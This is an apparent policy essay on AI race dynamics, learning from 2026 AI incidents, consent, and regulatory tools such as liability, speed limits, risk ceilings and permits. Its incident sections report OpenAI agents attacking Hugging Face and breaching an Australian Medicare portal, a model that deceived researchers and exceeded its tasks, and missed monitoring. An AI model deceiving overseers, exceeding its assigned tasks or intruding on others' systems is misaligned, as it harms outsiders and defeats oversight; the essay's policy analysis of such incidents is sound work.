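Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less capability it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

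If the two states discover that they are far apart in capability, the leader can be careful and the laggard has little reason to cut corners, but if they discover that they are close, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. This second effect is strongest when even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Suppose that losing such a race deprives a state of 90 per cent of the prize. A leader that is 0.9 units of capability ahead then takes no risk. At half that lead, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and at a tenth of it, 90 per cent. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is then safer than secrecy.

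Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without proving it, and the US Air Force privately concluded that it was far behind. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In the space race, by contrast, openness spurred competition, because the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest and the Americans hurried to catch up. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, and neither shows how decisive a race in AI would be.

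Companies may also need to know whether a rival has stopped. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would sustain such a pause.

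In their model, two firms develop a technology, and the danger depends on how far the leader has got. A firm can stop at any time and keep earning from what it has built, but it cannot restart. Each firm compares the risk of continuing with what it would gain if its rival made no further progress. In one illustration, counting time in years, the yearly rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 21 months. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they build, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and both stop after one year, when the rate of disaster reaches that level. If customers prefer the better product, progress appears to be worth 0.8 a year, and the firms can continue for three and a half years, which raises the total chance of disaster from 22 to 78 per cent. These risks are far higher than most people would assign to AI, but the example shows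 how much danger competition can add even when both firms know the risk exactly.

The firms do at least stop, because each can see immediately that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger continues too. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is slow enough, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, being able to see a rival stop can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes that temptation.

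A published safety lesson does not give a firm this assurance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) even when achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

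Suppose that two firms are equally likely to finish first and that the winner gains 10 if all goes well. There is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, in which each firm would lose 20. A firm with no rival would not build the system, because it would expect to lose 2. But a firm that believes its rival will build the system anyway expects to lose 5 if it races and 8 if it stays out, so it races. It would stay out only if doing so cut the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent.

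Now suppose both firms learn that the risk is 60 per cent. Each loses 10 by racing and 12 by staying out, so they still race. In this example, a firm that expects the other to continue will race at any risk short of certain disaster. Both would gladly stop together, as Hassabis and Amodei said they would. Firms may therefore learn the lesson and believe it without acting on it.

A firm will adopt another's safety method if doing so takes little time, and may adopt it faster in a race if customers want it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leading state may also secure a lagging state's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology by sharing other technical discoveries in return. This reduces risk by giving the lagging state a reason not to race.

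### A climb to Armageddon

Many people who accept that firms will ignore reports and test results still hope that a small disaster would make those firms change course. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, makes a much stranger argument about small disasters, using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because a fall from four feet may break a bone, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

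They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

- People are sure that AI will suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
- If people take safety measures, they should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

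It follows that people should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which step of the argument to reject.

The first step is the weakest, because a failure may never happen and safety work may be what prevents it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve while causing damage stays easy, and that even a balance between safety and danger will sometimes tip toward danger. These are good reasons to expect some risk every year, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent this year and halves each year after, it never reaches zero, but there is at least a 98 per cent chance that no failure ever happens.

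The argument can still hold even if a later failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety work a failure would happen soon and do 1 unit of harm, and that with safety work any failure would come later and do 10 units. Safety work would then reduce expected harm only if it had more than a 90 per cent chance of preventing the failure altogether.

That calculation assumes that people would learn from the small failure and so avoid the large one. If they might suffer the large one anyway, the small failure is an extra harm and safety work is easier to justify.

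| Chance that the large failure follows the small one anyway | Chance of preventing failure that safety work must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% or more | 0% |

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that with AI, the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Their argument therefore depends, like the argument from learning, on small failures prompting correction. It is much weaker in a race like the one above, where bad news changes nothing.

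They also consider the defense of safety work that a more serious first failure would teach more. They reply that if safety work makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. But if the climber goes back up after each fall, a low fall doesn't prevent a high one later.

The third step fails for measures that limit how powerful AI becomes. Chalk resembles a guardrail that makes a company confident enough to give its agents more dangerous jobs. Refusing to build a more powerful agent is more like keeping the climber near the ground, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible implications. They also give the example of handles fixed to the rock, which let the climber go higher but give her something to grab if she falls. Monitoring an agent's actions may work the same way, since it allows wider use but can also interrupt an attack.

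### What OpenAI did with its warnings

None of the known incidents of 2026 came close to being a failure in Cappelen and colleagues' sense. They were small enough for developers to learn from without serious harm, so they give some idea of how developers respond to such lessons.

OpenAI made substantial changes after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune (2026), it learned of the attack only a week later. It paused training new models for two weeks, increased its monitoring of agents and improved the isolation of its test environments. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra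 in September, it said its safeguards included monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use.

OpenAI went further on 28 September, confirming that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected a major improvement, particularly on tasks done without human help. In internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

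This is the best evidence in 2026 that a leading developer will give up something valuable because of a safety lesson. It supports the argument for toleration less strongly, because OpenAI learned the lesson in its own tests, before any customer used the model. It is also weak evidence of how much risk OpenAI would accept in a release. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outsiders in about a third of runs in AISI's closed scenarios, though its reasoning usually described the responses as fabricated.

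### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was much slower to tell the people its agents had affected. On 18 June, one agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed public and non-public files. It needed no account or password, because a flaw in the public reporting page let it run commands on the server.

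Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes what followed, relying mainly on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read the email the next day and told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

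For about eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agent had exploited the flaw, because the company's monitoring had failed. Once it knew, OpenAI chose to wait nearly four more weeks before telling the agency. It says that it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It could have reported the flaw in a day without explaining why the agent had exploited it, and the agency could then have started repairs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

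The Australian side then took 12 days to ask for details, so even a warning that arrives may not be acted on promptly. But the case also supports the hope that one failure helps to uncover others. Without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have looked through its records from June.

Ding's theory fits this case only loosely. A rival would have learned little about OpenAI's progress from a private email about a flaw in a government website, so fear of speeding up the race explains the delay poorly. Caution about an embarrassing incident may explain it better, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

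### Whether other developers changed

There is less evidence that one company's accident changes what another does. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a delay expensive.

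Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were better. But in the same month it found the intrusion that its earlier search had missed, and in October it ended live web access for its internal evaluations after reviewing its own models' behavior. So the clearest changes at both companies followed incidents involving their own models. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic was also reacting to OpenAI's incidents, since a company that searches its records after a rival's accident can find problems of its own and truthfully give those as the reason for changing.

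By September Amodei had published a post, *We must pace the frontier*, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites. The post's title suggests that he wanted developers to control their speed together, which is consistent with refusing to slow down alone.

A few months of incidents at two companies suggest that developers act most readily on lessons that concern their own systems and can be applied without waiting for anyone else, such as the need to isolate a test environment. By that pattern, they would be less ready to abandon a risky path while rivals stay on it. The evidence is too limited to settle how the industry would respond to a larger failure.

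### People who never agreed to the experiment

Even if developers shared every lesson and acted on it, the people exposed to the risk might object that nobody asked them. Haggstrom raised this objection to Bostrom's case for an early launch. It is especially strong against the argument from learning, because that argument justifies putting people in danger partly by what others will learn.

Medicine has strict rules for putting some people at risk to benefit others. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The Belmont Report, which a US commission published in 1979, separates treatment from research. A doctor who offers a risky treatment hopes to help the patient, while a researcher wants knowledge that may help somebody else. Research therefore needs independent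 review as well as consent, and its burdens should not fall on people who are unlikely to share in the benefits.

US rules let a review board waive consent for research if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise. Anthropic's experiment on random webpages, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, might have met the first condition but would have been hard to justify under the second, because the company could have used saved copies of the pages. Whether premise 2 holds also depends on whether alternatives were available.

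These rules would not automatically cover such a case. They apply mainly to research that the US government funds or regulates, and they protect the people researchers study. Anthropic was studying its model, so the police were bystanders, like the software maintainer in AISI's July test. But it would be odd if people deserved less protection because the experimenters were not studying them.

Defenders of tolerating risky development can reply that every policy imposes risk on someone who has not agreed to it. If governments stop a risky line of AI development, some patients may die waiting for a treatment it would have produced, and they won't have consented to that risk either. A rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid pausing a system's development as well as launching it. Societies already permit cars, power stations and new chemicals without asking each person they might harm.

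The reply defeats any demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that all ways of imposing risk are equally fair. A company that sends an agent into somebody's computer does something to that person, whereas a government that delays a product usually leaves people as they were. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally, although those who care only about outcomes do not. The reply is also more convincing when the risk is justified by direct benefits than when it is justified by lessons. If early access to AI saves patients' lives, those patients are among the people exposed to the risk, as in medical treatment. If the benefit is knowledge for the designers of a later system, tolerating the risk looks more like research and should meet a standard closer to the one for research.

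Emergency medicine offers a possible compromise. US rules let doctors test some treatments on patients too ill to consent, such as those in cardiac arrest, but only if the treatment might directly benefit them. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand and tell the public about the study and its results. A society could ask something similar of AI developers whose tests might affect outsiders.

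Public opinion offers little support for tolerating risky AI development, and developers cannot claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. These answers don't show support for any particular policy, since people who want slower progress might still oppose a ban.

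Compensation could make the arrangement fairer. In the trial at *p* = 0.3, suppose that users receive all the benefits and outsiders suffer all the damage. Over the two years, users gain 1.63 on average and outsiders lose 1.2. The net gain is the same 0.43 as before, but the outsiders have no reason to welcome the trial. If users or the developer paid them at least 1.2 in advance, or covered the full damage whenever it occurred, nobody would lose on average. A developer that had to pay would also stop running trials like the one at *p* = 0.6. No payment can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them all, so their only protection against that risk is a say in the decision before anyone takes it.

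## Rules between permission and prohibition

People with a say in a risky trial may want to attach conditions instead of refusing it. A government can let developers study a system without selling it, limit how widely people use it, or allow free use and charge developers for the damage. These rules differ in how much harm they prevent and how much people can still learn under them.

### Bans, taxes and liability

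Gans compares four rules in his model of two research paths. In the earlier example, path A had reached a quality of 1 when its first users discovered that it did harm of 1.5. Path B had made no progress and might do the same harm. The government can ban research on A, ban its use, tax its users by the amount of the harm, or make the users and developers of either path pay afterwards for any harm it does. Gans assumes that the government can ban or tax a technology only after evidence of harm appears.

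The table gives the average gain across the economy in the next round. As before, a path with a quarter of the scientists has a 50 per cent chance of success.

| Rule | Scientists on A, if B's risk is 0.2 | Average gain | Scientists on A, if B's risk is 0.4 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on research into A | 0% | 0.075 | 0% | −0.038 |
| Ban on using A | 0% | 0.350 | 0% | 0.200 |
| Tax on using A | 3% | 0.363 | 3% | 0.218 |
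| Liability for both paths | 8% | 0.367 | 24% | 0.247 |
| No rule | 88% | 0.280 | 88% | 0.251 |
| Best possible plan | 13% | 0.368 | 80% | 0.269 |

A research ban does worst because it stops scientists from improving A but lets firms keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good. A ban on use ends that harm and moves scientists to B just as completely, since nobody will pay for improvements to A if using it is banned.

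The tax also ends the harm, because the existing version of A is not worth 1.5 to anyone. But a version with a quality of 2 would be worth the tax, so a few scientists keep working on one, and society keeps the chance that they succeed.

Liability improves on the tax because it also covers B. Under the tax, users of B pay nothing, since nobody has yet shown that B is harmful. Under liability they know that they may have to pay later, so B looks less attractive and more scientists stay with A. The two rules have the same effect once everyone knows that both paths are harmful, which is why Gans ranks liability only as at least as good as the tax. (His formula for how many sectors choose A under liability has a plus sign where his argument requires a minus. The figures here use the minus.)

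At a risk of 0.4, society would do slightly better with no rule than with any of the four. Each rule pushes scientists from A, which has a known harm, towards B, whose risk nobody fully pays for. Gans accepts that the best policy may then be to subsidize A.

All four rules start after the harm has been discovered. Gans's ranking therefore covers how to use a lesson, but not whether people should have run the first round to get it. Both bans also end research on A, including any that might find a remedy.

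Liability could increase or reduce learning. A firm that will have to pay for damage has a reason to test its system before release, and Gans expects such testing to reduce mistakes. But it also has a reason to keep quiet about harm that outsiders have not noticed.

### When the harm is too large to charge for

Gans's ranking applies to harms equivalent to between one and two steps of progress. If the harm is smaller than one step, even the first version of A is worth using and there is no case for banning it. The case for a ban is stronger above two steps, where even an improved A is not worth using.

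Liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm, so Gans caps the penalty at what the technology earns. Liability still does at least as well as the tax in his model, because a partial charge on a technology of uncertain safety is better than none.

Both rules can still be far too weak. Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and β is 0.9, and that the developer can never pay more than the 1 it earned that year. It then expects to gain 1 − *p*, so it expects to profit from releasing the system unless harm is certain. At *p* = 0.5, the developer expects to gain 0.5 in the first year, while society expects to lose 1. Even including the value of what people learn, society's expected total over two years is −0.55.

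A government can narrow this gap by requiring developers to buy insurance before they start. An insurer with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay 4 would charge at least 2, twice what the developer hopes to earn. Insurance is no use against a catastrophe that kills everyone, so a government has to prevent that kind of catastrophe before the developer releases the system.

### A limit on speed

Regulators usually know less about a system than the company that built it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule that best protects society when the regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They found that the best rule is a fixed entry fee followed by free experimentation up to a hard quota. This resembles a regulatory sandbox, which regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted for financial technology by 2020.

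Below the quota, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so it will stop if it learns something bad enough. Since it is keener on the technology than the regulator, the regulator would want to stop then too. The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where each month without an accident leaves the developer just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. They find no limit to how badly society could do under a tax that simply rises with the amount of development.

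A tax can also fail because the regulator misjudges the developer's interests. With *b* at 1 and *d* at 4, society should stop once *p* passes 0.25, if it expects to learn nothing more. A developer that bears half the damage would continue until *p* reached 0.5, and a tax of 0.5 a year would make it stop at 0.25. But if the developer bears only a quarter, the same tax stops it only at 0.5, whereas a quota limits the damage whatever share it bears.

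In their later paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the quota change over time. Their adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for the technology in each period, and the developer may stay below it without paying anything. To set the limit, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. It revises this plan as more evidence arrives, whether from use or with time.

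In the earlier example of learning from permanent use, the best plan at *p* = 0.2 was to start at 69 per cent of full use and expand to 100 per cent if no harm appeared. As a speed limit, this means the regulator caps use at 69 per cent for the first year, then lifts the cap or leaves it in place. Without the cap, a developer that bore half the damage would go straight to full use. The cap raises the value to society from 0.38 to 0.43. At *p* = 0.26, a cap of 47 per cent turns a loss of 0.08 into a gain of 0.12.

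Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the developer learns in private and however much more it cares about gains than harms. A developer that knows no more than the regulator will expand as far as the cap allows, and society gets what the regulator could have achieved by running the technology itself. A developer that expands more slowly must have learned something worrying or think it might, and its caution leaves society at least as well off.

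Other rules can match this guarantee at the outset. The second theorem, which assumes a finite number of technology levels, is that the regulator might eventually do better by changing any of these rules, but not by changing the speed limit. Developers who foresaw a change could speed up or hold back to influence it.

The regulator needs to measure how far the developer has scaled the technology, gather its own evidence of harm and enforce the cap, but it does not need to know what the developer knows or wants. Scale is awkward to measure for AI agents because a developer can keep the number of customers constant while giving its agents more computing power or wider permissions.

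The speed limit is also only as good as the regulator's evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer certain of the harm would lose by continuing, but the developer in this report's first example did not lose, because it bore so little of the damage. Such a developer would go up to the limit whatever it learned, so society would not benefit from its private knowledge.

### A ceiling and a deadline

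A government could cap the risk instead of the scale. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (not Joshua Gans) works out when a government can promise both a maximum monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay.

Gan models the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 per cent. A laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, capability research and safety research. The ceiling limits the combined risk from three companies to about 5 per cent a month. The deadline allows each stage of capability to arrive at most 12 months late, because Gan assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

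Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

These figures use a "fitted" productivity, at which a month of safety research with the usual share of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If research were only 0.57 times as productive, the 17 months of work would take all 30 months. If it were any less productive than that, no rule could satisfy both promises.

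Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For the first year, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research and does not improve its models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of the total instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research.

The probability of catastrophe under this policy is 8 per cent, even at the lowest productivity for which it works. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13 per cent of the value of five years of services, because better models and more computing power make the later years worth far more. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, 7.5 months of pure safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent. Gan leaves open whether any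 policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

The inputs are judgments, most of them taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan notes that other forecasters put the full-speed risk at 25 per cent or less. The 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same if the ceiling falls in proportion to that risk, but they still depend on the other judgments.

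The policy also depends on a version of premise 3, because what researchers learn from the first and weakest model has to protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over to the stronger models, the policy fails even at the fitted productivity.

A monthly ceiling on risk does not by itself keep the total risk low. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy has a lower total because its risk is far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cares about the total should therefore cap that as well.

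### Proposals to pace AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options for the United States, each with a different effect on learning.

| Option | Example | Effect on learning |
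|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | People keep using existing models, but developers have no computing power for safety research |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Developers must publish their safety research |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Developers may use only models at least nine months old | The public will probably use a model before developers build others with it |
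| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Developers gain by finding evidence that a system is safe |

The pause fits poorly with the argument that risky development is justified by what it teaches. It lets researchers keep learning from systems in use but limits what they can learn in the laboratory, even though closed tests have taught them more about why agents attack outsiders than live incidents have. The AI Futures Project would prefer to include safety research in a pause, but doubts that regulators could distinguish it from capability research.

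The second option relies on publication to solve that problem. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to improve its products would have to give the results to its competitors. Publication would also help with premise 6, because every developer could read the results. The AI Futures Project admits that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to the systems they sell.

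The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap ideal if a government implements it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a future period. A company could then lower its estimate by choosing a safer but less efficient design, a choice that a limit on computing power would not reward. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and because the estimates are subjective, a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

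The example cap of 1 per cent a month is also very high. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the earlier example of two linked paths, learning justified a yearly risk of 0.007 per cent, and the cap allows more than a thousand times that. The AI Futures Project defends a figure of this size on other grounds, as roughly what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

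*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests these options under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. Minimum shares of computing power reduce the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The risk cap reduces it by 74 points in the best case but raises it by 24 in the worst. The limit on research models can raise it by 12 points. Delay can increase the risk if safety researchers learn little in the meantime, because people live with dangerous models for longer.

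A pacing rule must also specify who gives up computing power for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the choices by the services lost. If a finished system would let the laboratory devote more than about 63.5 per cent of its computing power to customers, taking the power from today's customers loses fewer services, because slower research would delay that gain. Below that figure, taking some from capability research loses fewer. In his main example, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent.

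In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei agreed that a pause made little sense in 2023, but argued that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

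One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and he wrote that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. In August, Anthropic had seen no need to slow down, so this is some evidence that one developer can learn from another's accident, although the firm commitment covered evaluators and not speed.

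By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also holds that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that governments need institutions able to evaluate the most advanced models. Speed limits require such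 institutions because a regulator that depended on a developer for all its evidence could not set limits independently.

### Preparing before restricting

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should first build institutions to oversee AI and postpone most restrictions. They want governments to collect reports from developers, require audits, protect whistleblowers, test models and write rules that take effect only if a stated trigger occurs. They support almost unlimited spending on this preparation because they think even a small chance of better handling a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would justify the cost.

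Winter and Bullock argue for waiting because governments have been bad at predicting technology. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the figure. Winter and Bullock therefore want regulators, who can act faster, to define which models a law covers.

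This plan suits the argument from learning well because it treats information as the main product of early regulation. Its weakness is that society could become locked into one path while officials build expertise, even if the government can still choose its rules. Winter and Bullock say preparation must start early because institutions take years to build, and so do alternative technologies.

State laws already require developers to disclose some of the information that Winter and Bullock want. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock note that this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks.

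New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish similar plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

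Audits matter because developers may not follow the plans they publish, and most published them before any law required it. An independent auditor could check, for example, whether a company that promised isolated tests had disconnected them from the internet. Anthropic's own staff failed for months to notice that tests meant to be isolated were still connected.

Incident reports are useful only if the law covers the right incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident. A 15-day limit would have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach sooner only if the regulator had counted a breach that did so little damage as reportable. No deadline would have helped before OpenAI noticed the breach.

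Winter and Bullock want developers to publish information that is not sensitive and report the rest to a federal agency, because most states cannot store and analyse confidential reports securely. Ding's model, in which confidential warnings were safer than public ones, supports this division.

### What a permit should require

A government could combine these rules in a temporary permit to use a risky system on certain terms. If the developer justifies the permit by what people will learn, the terms should make that learning likely.

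The application should state the question the developer will answer through real use and the result that would end the permit. The developer will find it harder to explain away a bad result that it described in advance.

The developer should also have to show that neither a closed test nor a safer system could answer the question. A narrow enough question would make this too easy to show, as it would under the US rule on gain-of-function research, so the regulator should write the question.

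The permit should allow only as much use as is needed to answer the question, and the regulator should expand it only as evidence comes in. Someone must also measure how many intrusions the developer's monitoring misses. Evaluators could stage harmless intrusions by agents and count how many the developer finds. If it finds three out of ten, a year without reported intrusions is weak evidence of how its agents behave.

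A regulator must decide in advance what happens if it runs out of time to test a model. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed federal framework in which developers must submit models to government testers before release. The testers cannot block a release, and if they miss a deadline, developers may release the model anyway, so the strength of the rule depends on the testers' capacity.

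Suppose *p* is 0.3 and a year of testing finds three-quarters of harmful systems. A completed test is worth 0.43, as in the earlier table of laboratory tests. Releasing a system after a year without a completed test is worth −0.18, and holding it back is worth zero. If testers finish only a fifth of their reviews and developers may release the unreviewed systems, the average value is −0.06, so society would be better off refusing every application. If developers must hold those systems back, the average value is 0.09. Release by default makes sense only for systems that look worth using on present evidence, which in this example means those with *p* below 0.25.

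Reporting terms should depend on what each recipient can do with the information. People whose systems an agent has entered need to hear within days so they can make repairs. The regulator needs the full evidence in confidence, and other developers need any testing or safety method they can copy. The permit can avoid much of the argument over which incidents are "critical" by requiring a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, however little damage it does.

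The developer should insure the people outside the trial and help pay for an alternative. When path A had a 0.3 chance of proving harmful, a year of research that made path B ready to replace it was worth 16 per cent of A's yearly benefit. A fee of up to that amount would therefore be worth charging if it paid for that research. Before renewing the permit, the regulator should also guard against lock-in by checking that large customers could still work without the system.

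A developer whose system might cause human extinction should have to show that the added risk is acceptably low before any permit allows the system's use. The evidence should come from closed tests and weaker systems.
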